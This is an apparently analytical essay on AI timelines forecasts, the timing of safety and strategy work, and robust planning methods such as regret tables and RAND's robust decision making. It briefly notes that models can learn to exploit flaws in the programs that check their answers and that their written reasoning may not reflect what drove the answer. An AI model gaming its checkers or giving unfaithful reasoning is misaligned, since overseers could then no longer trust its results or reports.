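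In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the increase may come from dropping the old predictions about coding tests and computing power, including the SWE-bench prediction that had done badly. The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research scored lowest in the grading. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that this was mainly because the team had changed its mind about the size of the effect, not about how fast it was growing. By November, the AI Futures Project had titled its next update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The title reflects a revised forecast, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the original one was right.

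The scenario's mistakes about 2026 mostly concern society and governments. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the largest was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though the team wondered if it had chosen a poor survey to measure this. The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and made acquiring chips an overriding priority, but neither had happened. AI companies' security was also weaker than predicted. The scenario was much more accurate about the gap between Chinese and American models, which it predicted would be about six months. The team's best measure put it at about four months, which is probably an underestimate.

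*AI 2027* and the 2021 essay therefore have similar weaknesses, which is a reason to trust Kokotajlo's forecasts of AI's abilities more than his forecasts of how people will respond, though only a modest one because the two texts share an author and a method. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet measure whether an AI system really has the goals its developers intended, so predictions about goals can't be checked the way predictions about test scores can. The grading is therefore weak evidence about the part of the scenario that matters most for safety.

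### Karnofsky's assumptions after four years

Planners who use Karnofsky's nearcast need to know which of its assumptions still fit.

| Assumption in 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI learns by trial and error | Holds, though people give less of the feedback |
| People can't say much about what goes on inside a model | Mostly holds |
| Economic growth is below 30% a year | Holds easily |
| AI can't fully automate science | Holds |
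| A leading company can delay deployment by 6–24 months for safety | Probably false |

Companies still train models on people's ratings, but they also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model can then train on far more problems than people could grade. It can also learn to exploit flaws in the program that checks its answers, so safety researchers have to look for those flaws as well as flaws in human judgment.

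Models are somewhat less opaque than they were. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a model uses, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. But this written reasoning doesn't always match what determined the answer, and nobody can reliably check a model's goals by looking inside it.

The assumptions about growth and science have held up better. World economic growth is about a tenth of Karnofsky's limit, and even at Anthropic, people are involved in every part of AI research.

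The assumption about delay has fared worst. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American company is at most two months ahead. If so, and it waits six months while a rival carries on, it will end up at least four months behind. An agreement among all the American companies would help, but Chinese companies, estimated to be four months behind, would catch up before the six months were over. Karnofsky did allow that the closest competitors might be just as cautious. The heads of several companies have said they support a slower pace, but none of them has to wait for the others.

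Four of the five continuity assumptions appear to have held, but Magma's plan depends most on the false one, because its whole decision is whether to deploy or wait. The plan would fail even if the other four were all correct. A safety team that had planned on a year of extra testing would now have to do most of that testing before the model was finished, or persuade several companies to wait together.

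The four successes are also provisional, because the nearcast's assumptions have to hold when transformative AI is about a year away, and nobody knows whether it is that close now. If it arrives in 2027, the nearcast will have described the background conditions well in most respects, but if it arrives in 2045, checking the assumptions in 2026 will have shown very little about whether they held when it mattered.

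### How far ahead can people forecast?

All these checks cover six and a half years or less, while some forecasts put advanced AI decades away. Evidence about forecasts over such long periods is scarce and not very encouraging. The research group Arb graded old predictions by well-known futurists, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* graded Kokotajlo's on the same scale, from 0 for wrong to 2 for right. Isaac Asimov, whose predictions were for an average of 36 years ahead, scored 0.82. Kokotajlo scored 1.43, although the yearly counts in the table above imply about 1.34. The evaluator called the comparison somewhat unfair because Kokotajlo's predictions were for only one to three years ahead.

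The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 of events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes. If changes in AI policy are more like border changes than the spread of nuclear weapons, asking more experts may not improve a plan for 2050 much.

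A forecast can also fail because of a single number. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when people could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that she was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But it found that better algorithms had made training about 200% more efficient each year, not about 30% as she had assumed. Over five years, training becomes about 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

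Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made most of the easy improvements. She said it was the number she was least sure of. Kokotajlo originally left algorithmic progress off his list because he thought it was too closely tied to timelines, and he agreed to add it only after a reader pointed out the gap. The 2020 estimates of chip prices and company budgets were already nearly right, so refining them further would have helped planners little.

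## Which problems to work on now and which to leave until later

Distant forecasts are unreliable, so it can be better to leave some problems until advanced AI is closer. But some work takes so long that anyone who waits for better forecasts will finish too late.

### Ord's five considerations

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. His main reason for waiting is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it.

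Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that regulation was more urgent, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She couldn't have known this in advance, but she could have relied less on luck by waiting.

His other four considerations favour starting early. One is course setting, or checking whether people are heading in the wrong direction and redirecting them if they are. A charity that is training specialists for the wrong risk wastes far less effort if it discovers this in the first year rather than the tenth. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, such as a degree or political influence, and people who get it sooner can use it for longer. Growth means using labour now to get more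 labour later, for example by investing money or recruiting people.

The last is serial depth, the number of stages people have to complete one after another. However many builders there are, they can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may be similar. Ord gave an example from arms control in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer nuclear bombers, and somebody eventually suggested sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord said people come up with such ideas after thinking about a problem for a long time. If AI treaties need equally clever ways to prove compliance, hiring a hundred people in the final year may not produce them.

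However, Ord felt least sure about the serial depth consideration. He didn't know how many years ahead such research has to start, and the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and leave more of the research on specific risks until afterwards. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, supporters and political influence because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much. If both comparisons are with the same later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of specific research that year. These were guesses, but even if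 each favours recruiting by a factor of three too much, an hour of recruiting was still worth about ten hours of specific research.

Ord made some exceptions. Early research on a specific risk can show whether the risk is real, or make the subject respectable enough to attract many more academics. It can also help keep a movement going, because few people stay interested in a cause that stays abstract for decades. In each case the early research is useful mainly because it leads to better course setting or more growth.

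### How a shorter wait changes the advice

Ord's advice assumed that advanced AI was decades away. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, while the leading AI researchers among them said 2050. He guessed that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred extra hours later. A movement that grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to become a hundred times as large, so his guess was reasonable if people had 25 to 35 years. In three years the same movement would grow by only 73%. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2029 can therefore agree with the whole essay and still spend most of her time on direct work.

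Some of the growth Ord hoped for happened. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord writes that he didn't know what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years earlier, and that hundreds of people now work in the field. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. But Ord chose successes as his examples, and many attempts to start a field or a movement fail.

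Readers disagree about whether people followed the advice closely enough. Twelve years after Ord published the essay, the Effective Altruism Forum promoted its copy, which came from the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether people should have spent more of the intervening decade on funding, influence and general expertise. One reader hesitated to question a marked success but felt that talent and money had several times been drawn away from promising sources of growth.

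Ord's median date is now 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had harmful goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years. With so much uncertainty, he argues, a project shouldn't be dismissed just because it might finish too late. A book, for example, takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and find readers. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

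He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. But he expects AI safety and governance to be less neglected later, so direct work is more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

The 80% figure depends heavily on Ord's forecast. People who accept the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 should expect a book begun now to lose at least a third of its value, and probably much more.

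### The case for postponing late problems

In 2014 Ord briefly mentioned that later researchers would have better tools. *Which questions can't we punt?* (that is, leave for later) centres on that point. The post, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a third author, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum around the start of 2026. It is about AI strategy, meaning research into how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI.

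There are already more strategic questions than researchers have time to answer. At some point AI will make far more of this research possible, and more people will be paying attention. Work done today on a question that can wait until then could lose nearly all its value, unless it helps people before then or makes the extra capacity arrive sooner. The paper concludes that researchers should concentrate on decisions people will face before the extra capacity arrives, even if later decisions are more important.

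The size of the loss depends on how quickly the benefits of further research diminish. Suppose every doubling of the work on a question is equally valuable. If people do 10 years of work on the question before they need an answer, an extra year adds 10% to the total. If AI systems raise that total to the equivalent of 1,000 years, an extra year adds only 0.1% and is worth about a hundredth as much.

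*Which questions can't we punt?* defines an early period that ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's. The paper's eyeballed guess is that this will take about 5 years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. With a range that wide, a question arising in 2033 could fall either during the early period or after it.

Their rule is that a question about a later stage should wait unless there is a positive reason to work on it now. It isn't enough for the subject to be important and neglected. As these examples show, the rule usually defers some questions within a subject rather than the whole subject.

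| Subject | Could wait | Worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI agents | Rules for managing weaker AI systems |
| AI safety | How governments should use or align superintelligence | Dangers from earlier systems; making AI safe enough to trust with later problems |
| Coups | Preventing coups that require very powerful AI | Guarding against earlier coups; building coalitions |
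| Space | How to divide up galaxies | A rough idea of what could happen, and clearer concepts |
| Deals with AI | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI able to make deals will exist before people want to make them |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of self-report from an AI | Which early decisions would be hard to reverse |

The row on AI safety is closely tied to background conditions. The paper criticizes some work on superintelligence for seeming to assume that it will appear in a world much like ours. It expects smaller transformations to come first, so it favors studying which institutions will still matter and which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work. It would look further ahead only as far as a "foresight horizon", beyond which it treats its own conclusions as unreliable.

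They also make several exceptions:

- It is often worth asking whether a problem will arise early.
- Research that helps AI become useful for strategy sooner can be valuable even if its subject is a late problem.
- People should usually make a cheap first attempt at a question, in case they are wrong that it can wait.
- Clearer concepts may be useful for a long time, because AI might learn to work within existing concepts before it can invent good new ones.
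- Some theoretical questions may need so many years of successive work that people have to begin now.

Most of these exceptions are forms of Ord's course setting, growth or serial depth. They are sensible, but they make the rule easier to evade, because almost anyone can describe a favourite problem that should wait as a search for clearer concepts. One commenter was sceptical of such conceptual work because it seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

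The same commenter suggested another reason to do some work on late problems. People may have to try a piece of research themselves before they can tell whether an AI is doing it well, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. That would justify a few trial projects in each subject, though not a large programme.

### What if the extra capacity doesn't arrive in time?

Ord made the main objection in the comments. He accepted that the argument would work if we knew which questions would receive more than a hundred times as much work before anyone needed the answers. But we don't know that, because an intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that doesn't study the question, AI might be slow to improve at the kind of thinking it requires, or people might need an answer sooner than expected.

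Suppose there is a chance *p* that AI does a hundred times as much work in time, which leaves today's work with a hundredth of its value. Otherwise today's work keeps its full value. On average it keeps

(1 − *p*) + *p*/100

of the value it would have if no help were coming. The last column of the table shows how many times more valuable a late problem would have to be, before this discount, to match an early one.

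| Chance that AI does the work in time | Value that remains | Advantage the late problem needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | none |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 10.9% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50 times |

Ord pointed out that a person's best project on a late problem is often more than twice as good as their best project on an early one. For example, an expert in space law might be far more useful on space governance than on AI rules for hospitals. She should then stay in space governance even if there is only a 50% chance that her work now will prove useful. Timing is therefore one factor among several, and doesn't by itself rule out any subject.

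It also affects how a community should divide its effort. If each doubling of work is equally valuable, the benefit of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem. The best division assigns researchers to each problem in proportion to its importance multiplied by the chance that their work won't become redundant. Suppose there are 66 researchers and two equally important problems, one early and one late. If work on the late problem has a 50% chance of becoming redundant, 44 people should work on the early problem and 22 on the late one. At 90%, the split is 60 and 6. Six people can do much more than a low-effort first attempt, so Ord's calculation supports more work on late problems than the post seems to.

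Ord was unsure how far his results depended on assuming that AI would provide either overwhelming help or none, but intermediate cases are fairly easy to add. Suppose AI is equally likely to do nothing, ten times as much work as people would have done, or a hundred times as much. Today's work would keep all of its value in the first case, about a tenth in the second and about a hundredth in the third, which averages 37%. Most of that average comes from the case where AI does nothing, so Ord's simplification has little effect on the result as long as that case is reasonably likely.

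### Cotton-Barratt's reply

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but had two objections to how Ord used it. The first was that work on a late problem pays off mainly in worlds where AI help doesn't come, so researchers should picture those worlds and ask how much they could achieve there. He expected those worlds to be significantly worse, but was unsure whether people would have more or less influence in them.

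The value a project keeps can depend heavily on how effective it would be in the worlds without AI help. At a 50% chance of redundancy, a project keeps about half its value. If it would be twice as effective as expected in those worlds, perhaps because nobody else has an answer ready, it keeps all its value. If it would be half as effective, perhaps because events are moving too fast for anyone to listen, it keeps only a quarter. Ord agreed that this was technically the right way to think. He said people can sometimes apply it by carrying out a project as though no AI advice will be available, but that this is harder when they are still choosing between projects.

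Cotton-Barratt also disputed Ord's claim that the chance of AI doing the work in time would rarely exceed 90%. He compared the situation to that of people before the Industrial Revolution, who could reasonably have predicted that the world would have much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. He thought tools for strategic research were obvious and desirable enough that somebody would probably build them before the most radical changes. He wanted to bet only part of the community's effort on this.

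Ord still thought that few questions would pass 90%. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools. New ideas take time to win acceptance, so the research may have to be finished long before the decision. And AI might become brilliant at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

The moon landing is a good analogy for dividing up galaxies, but a poor one for many other questions. It came more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began, so people had plenty of time to use their new industrial capacity. If AI automates its own research, the ability to do strategic research and the most urgent need for it might come within months of each other. On Forethought's silent path, where AI research speeds up before AI has changed much else, there may be almost no gap. A planner should therefore estimate the chance that each question can wait, starting with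 how long people will have between getting the tools and needing the answer.

Experience so far partly supports Ord's worry about uneven abilities. AI does much of the AI development work at Anthropic, but that work includes a lot of code, which is easier to check than a judgement about which institutions will survive. Ramez Naam's complaint that forecasters rely on tests a computer can mark applies even more strongly to strategy.

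People can also act now to make it more likely that AI will help with the problems they postpone. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast of computing needs, said that society needs a plan for redirecting AI labour towards the problems AI creates. She expects AI research to be automated in the early 2030s. Without a plan, companies might use nearly all the new labour to build better AI, leaving the postponed questions unanswered. Agreeing now to reserve computing power for safety and strategy could therefore be more useful than answering any one of those questions early.

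One commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategic research at all, or instead put all its effort into handing that work over to AI successfully. The commenter thought the two options might not differ much in practice, since doing the research may be among the best ways to learn how to hand it over. They would differ if the handover mainly requires money or access to computing power, which writing more papers won't provide.

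### Preparations with long lead times

The case for postponement is strongest for research that consists almost entirely of thinking. Another commenter observed that other preparations, such as monitoring and defence against biological threats, have different requirements and may face delays that more thinking can't remove. Building a coalition may take just as long.

Suppose a country needs a network of laboratories that can detect a new pathogen by 2033. Planning the network takes a year and building it takes four. If AI becomes good enough in 2031 to do the planning in a week, construction will still take until 2035, two years too late. Work should therefore begin in 2028 at the latest, even though AI will later do the planning much better. The latest safe starting date is the date of need minus all the time that AI won't save.

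Laws can have similar delays. Better AI might have drafted the EU's AI Act in a day, but governments would still have had to negotiate it, and companies would still have needed time to comply. Someone who wants a law in force by 2031 can't safely wait until 2030 for better advice about what to put in it.

Hurrying is also risky, because a network built in 2028 may look for the wrong pathogens. The country could reduce this risk by starting with the slow parts that are likely to be useful in any case, such as training laboratory staff and securing buildings, and choosing the tests when it knows more. This applies Ord's argument for general-purpose resources on a smaller scale.

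Some decisions also become harder to change once made. The commenter who compared AI research to hiring thought this was the best reason to work on AI welfare now. If companies start treating AI systems badly out of ignorance, they may continue out of habit after they learn more. Cheap, reversible precautions seem reasonable here, but a detailed code of AI rights could also set a bad precedent.

### Animal advocacy after advanced AI

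The timing problem is especially hard for animal advocates because some of their plans are meant to produce results only after advanced AI arrives. In *The future will be weirder than that*, Michael Dickens argues that many of these plans are designed for a future in which AI transforms science but leaves politics unchanged.

One of Dickens's examples is cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Some advocates expect AGI to make it cheap but see no obvious way for AGI to overcome the farm lobby's support for bans. Dickens replies that there is no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to still matter after AGI. An AI that can do everything people can do would also be better than them at campaigning and policy. He says that workshops teaching charity staff to use AI will eventually stop being useful too, because AI becomes easier to work with as it gets smarter, and the staff's skill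 at using it won't matter once it surpasses human workers.

He is right that a plan should explain why if it assumes AI can replace scientists but not lobbyists. His conclusion is most convincing for the period after advanced AI is widely used. Before then, a company could complete an advanced AI in 2031 and design a cheaper kind of meat in 2032 while this year's bans were still in force. That earlier period could last months or decades, depending on how quickly AI improves and spreads, so advocates can't dismiss regulation altogether.

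A major transformation doesn't always erase the effects of earlier work. People who campaigned for democracy and against slavery before the Industrial Revolution helped shape the societies that came after it. But humans still made the decisions in those societies, and Dickens warns that humans may not be making them after AGI.

Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote Forethought's article on early transformations, and Ben West reviewed what transformative AI means for animal welfare. Dickens endorses three of their recommendations for advocates: keeping some attention on possible lock-ins (decisions about animals that would be very hard to reverse), doing other exploratory research on how to help, and not focusing on *farmed* animals when thinking about the long-run future.

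Dickens's priorities fit the case for postponement fairly well. He thinks it is nearly impossible to say what strategies advocates should follow after AGI, since it will be a better strategist than they are, just as a weaker chess player can't predict a champion's moves. That question can wait, but advocates have to address lock-in before AGI arrives, because better advice is of little use once a decision is permanent. Dickens would also study whether AI that follows its own ethical judgement is better for animals than AI that accepts human correction, because developers may choose between the two before AGI exists.

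Ordinary campaigns can still be worthwhile if they help animals soon enough. Suppose a new law would improve the lives of a million hens a year from 2030 until advanced AI arrives, and that its effects then end. If advanced AI arrives in 2032, the law provides two million years of better life for hens. If it arrives in 2050, the law provides twenty million. If the two dates are equally likely, the average is eleven million, so an advocate who is unsure about timelines shouldn't value the law as though the early date were certain.

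Dickens agrees that planning for worlds where AGI doesn't come soon has value. He also sees some merit in the view that AI is too unpredictable to plan around, which would favour traditional campaigns with good near-term results. He objects to plans that depend on both revolutionary AI and today's regulations surviving it, because they fit neither case.

One reader accepted that advocates probably underrate how strange the future could be, but doubted that this should much change how they spend their money. The reader supported more strategy research and a greater ability to respond quickly, but was rather pessimistic that research on such a strange future could produce advice anyone could act on. If that pessimism is right, the ability to respond quickly is the better investment, because it doesn't require knowing the response in advance.

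Another reply seemed to imply that advanced AI would care about animals by default if it shared its developers' real intentions. Dickens answered that advocates would then have good reason to work on making AI share those intentions, which he would do by campaigning for a pause in AI development. He added that even if such an AI had a 90% chance of caring about animals, raising that chance to 91% could still be worth the money.

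Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers succeed in aligning AI, a 90% chance that aligned AI cares about animals, and no chance that misaligned AI does. The overall chance of a good result for animals is then 45%. Raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point brings it to 45.9%, while raising the chance that aligned AI cares about animals by one point brings it to 45.5%. The first improvement helps nearly twice as much, but far more people already work on alignment than on how AI will treat animals, so a small group of advocates may find the second much easier to achieve.

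## Making plans that hold up in several different worlds

Planners who can't wait for better forecasts and don't trust the ones they have can look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well under every plausible set of background conditions, even if it isn't the best plan under any of them. A small charity might prefer such a plan because it can't risk everything on one guess about who will control AI in 2032.

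In 2020 Kokotajlo suggested two ways to cope with an uncertain future. One is to reason in general terms that should still hold if the future is surprising, and the other is to check plans against a list of specific changes. He considered both valuable, but he usually reasoned in general terms, and he made the list partly because he thought the second method might yield some easy insights.

General reasoning tends to miss details that people need in order to choose what to do. "Stay on good terms with whoever controls the leading AI projects" is sound advice whether companies or governments control them, but a charity can't use it to decide whether to hire someone who knows engineers or someone who knows generals. The advice also applies only if somebody controls the projects, which would not be the case if anyone could download an advanced AI and run it at home.

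A list can expose that kind of assumption, since Kokotajlo's includes a leak of AI research. But a list presents changes one at a time, and they often cause damage in combination. If each of the 47 entries either happens or doesn't, there are 2^47 (about 140 trillion) possible worlds. Nobody can think about them all, and people who pick a few will probably pick the ones that make a good story.

### The random future generator

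The "Generate Future" button that Kokotajlo made with Asya Bergal picks combinations of changes at random. In his five-year method, the user assigns each change a probability of happening in the next five years and draws a random set of events. The user then revises the probabilities based on those events and draws again. Separate random numbers determine when AGI arrives.

Kokotajlo thinks this is less biased than the usual way of imagining a detailed future. People usually start with an important feature, such as a slow takeoff, and add details that seem to fit. They end up inventing a past to justify the ending, whereas real events follow from what came before. He also doubts he could pick events at random in his head, even if he had written down a probability for each.

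If ten independent changes each have a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. Someone imagining a typical future might still leave out all ten because each is unlikely. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years up to 2026 also moved forward in time, but he made his best guess at each step instead of drawing an outcome at random. A best guess leaves out most events that are less likely than not, so the essay was a poor way to find surprises.

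The button's main weakness is that it draws each event independently. Suppose a war and an economic collapse each have a 20% chance, and a war would raise the chance of a collapse to 60%. Both should happen in 12% of futures, but the button produces both in only 4%. Kokotajlo suggests redoing any future that seems silly, and choosing between contradictory events by flipping a coin or by seeing which fits the rest. The five-year steps also help, because a user who draws a war can raise the chance of a collapse in the next round, but they don't help when both events fall in the same round, such as a war in 2027 that causes a collapse in 2028.

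Redrawing futures that seem silly brings back some of the bias. If someone in 2019 had drawn a future with a pandemic that killed millions, the largest European war since 1945 and computers that write fluent essays, all before 2025, they might well have rejected it and drawn again. The ending can also influence the events before it. In one of Kokotajlo's own runs, the dice roll gave 2029 as the year AGI arrives, and he knew this when he adjusted the probabilities for 2025–2030. Using that knowledge was reasonable, since some changes make AGI more likely.

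The generator is therefore more useful for testing plans than for forecasting. A charity could generate 20 futures, ask how its plan would do in each, and look for what the failures have in common.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making does something similar with computer models. Lempert and Popper began developing it at RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert (2019) notes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the approach incorporates assumption-based planning, RAND's older method of looking for the assumptions a plan depends on.

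Analysts usually predict the future first and then recommend the best response. According to Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, this works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the solution, or choose a solution that fails when the forecast turns out wrong. Robust decision making runs the analysis "backward", starting with a plan and looking for the futures that would break it:

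1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions to see how the plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes.
4. The decision-makers compare possible improvements, revise the plan and test it again until they settle on one.

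*Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) uses "scenario" in an unusual sense, to mean a concise description of where a proposed policy is vulnerable. Analysts find these scenarios by testing the policy, so they don't have to decide beforehand which stories about the future are interesting.

A water agency in Southern California used the method in 2007. Its existing plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and recycling seven times as much water, but ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan through 2030 under 200 different sets of assumptions. The plan counted as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 cases. Nobody knew how likely each set of assumptions was, so this doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

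The analysts varied six factors and found that the plan did poorly only when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

RAND then tried keeping the same early steps but checking every five years whether projected demand exceeded supply, and changing the plan if the gap passed a set limit. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water early, which cut them to 25. The regular checks and changes therefore prevented about 90 of the 95 failures that the chosen plan avoided.

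The method can also test assumptions about politicians. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury thought it would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Under almost any other assumption about Congress, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Someone planning for advanced AI who assumes governments will leave AI companies alone could be making a similar mistake.

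Planning for advanced AI lacks the kind of model that both cases had. RAND could calculate what a drier climate would do to a water supply, but nobody has a tested model of what a government takeover would do to AI safety. A planner can go through the steps by hand, using rough judgements about a few dozen futures, but the conclusions will be no better than those judgements.

Looking for combinations is worthwhile even without a computer. The charity choosing between plan A, sending safety specialists to AI companies, and plan B, training officials to supervise AI projects, might realise that plan A would fail only if governments both took over AI projects and shut out outside specialists. If there is a 30% chance of a takeover and one takeover in four would shut them out, plan A has only a 7.5% chance of failing. The charity should then watch for rules about outsiders' access as well as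 for takeovers.

### A third plan for the charity

Now suppose that any takeover would damage plan A, as in the original example. The charity thinks of a plan C, in which it would develop safety tests that both companies and governments could use. Plan C is worth 85 in either world.

| | Similar world | Changed world | Average, if the chance of change is 30% | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
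| Plan A | 100 | 40 | 82 | 50 |
| Plan B | 60 | 90 | 69 | 40 |
| Plan C | 85 | 85 | 85 | 15 |

Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the world that actually comes about. If the world changes, plan A gives 40 and plan B, the best plan, gives 90, so A's regret is 50. Plan C's regret is 15 in a similar world and 5 in a changed one. One rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is plan C. People can apply this rule without probabilities, which helps when they can't agree on any.

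People who do use probabilities will often choose plan C too, because it has the best average whenever the chance of change is between 25% and about 83%. Plan A's average is above 85 only below that range, and plan B's only above it. Two colleagues who put the chance of a takeover at 30% and 75% would both choose plan C, so they don't have to settle their disagreement before they act.

The charity would do better still, averaging 91, if it could switch from plan A to plan B after a takeover at a loss of 20. But this depends on having enough warning. If it could switch in time in only a quarter of takeovers, the average would fall to about 84, slightly below plan C.

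The obvious objection to robust plans is that they can be mediocre in every world. Suppose plan C were worth only 65 in both worlds. Its worst-case regret would be 35, still the smallest of the three, but either plan A or plan B would do better on average whatever the chance of change. Plan C is best on average for some probabilities of change only if it is worth more than about 73 in both worlds. A charity that chose it at 65 would give up a lot of expected good to avoid the embarrassment of having picked the wrong plan.

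Worst-case regret can also depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose there were also a reckless plan worth 140 in a similar world and −100 in a changed one. At a 30% chance of change it averages 68, less than any of the others. But including it raises the worst-case regret of the original plan C, worth 85, to 55, while plan A's stays at 50. Minimising worst-case regret now means choosing plan A over plan C, even though neither plan has changed. Regret is useful for finding where a plan is exposed, but people who have even rough probabilities shouldn't choose by regret alone.

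### What recent scenario studies are for

Several groups have written scenarios about advanced AI that planners could test their plans against. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes eight. They differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops.

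*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and organises about 400 research questions around them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, instead tells one story in detail. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

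| Study | Purpose | Method | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Broaden policymakers' thinking | Two variables, revised after 26 interviews | No specific policy |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Compare strategies and find research questions | Four scenarios, partly from earlier writing, rated on four risks | Building the ability to halt AI development |
| AI Futures Project | Show a future worth aiming for | One history, told year by year | A US–China deal to slow AI |

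None of the three tries to describe the most likely future. Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for their impact, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a precaution. A planner can use the eight scenarios to check which plans they might regret, but not to work out an average. The scenarios also mostly concern the world after AGI, so the assumptions behind each one, such as how many chips a project needs and who can buy them, are more useful for studying background conditions.

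The MIRI team rates each of its scenarios on four risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "off switch" and later halt AI development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races for control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

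The third scenario is closest to today's world, but the team doubts that it can last, because governments are expected to get more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. The ratings come from people who already favoured a halt, and they describe the risks *if* a halt happens, which the team admits would be difficult to arrange. The case for having an off switch is more robust than the case for using it, because the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work would also help against terrorism. That gives even people who aren't worried about losing control of AI a reason to want it.

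Comparing the scenarios can also show that a measure is less robust than it seems. Better security at AI companies keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists, but security good enough to keep out foreign governments would undermine deterrence by sabotage. That deterrence works only if rival countries can see each other's progress and interfere with it. A planner who recommends better security should therefore say whom it is meant to keep out.

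*AI 2040* is nearly the opposite of a robust plan, because it depends on governments making a particular choice. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country has to behave believably. The story is meant to set a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, report that his team gives something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

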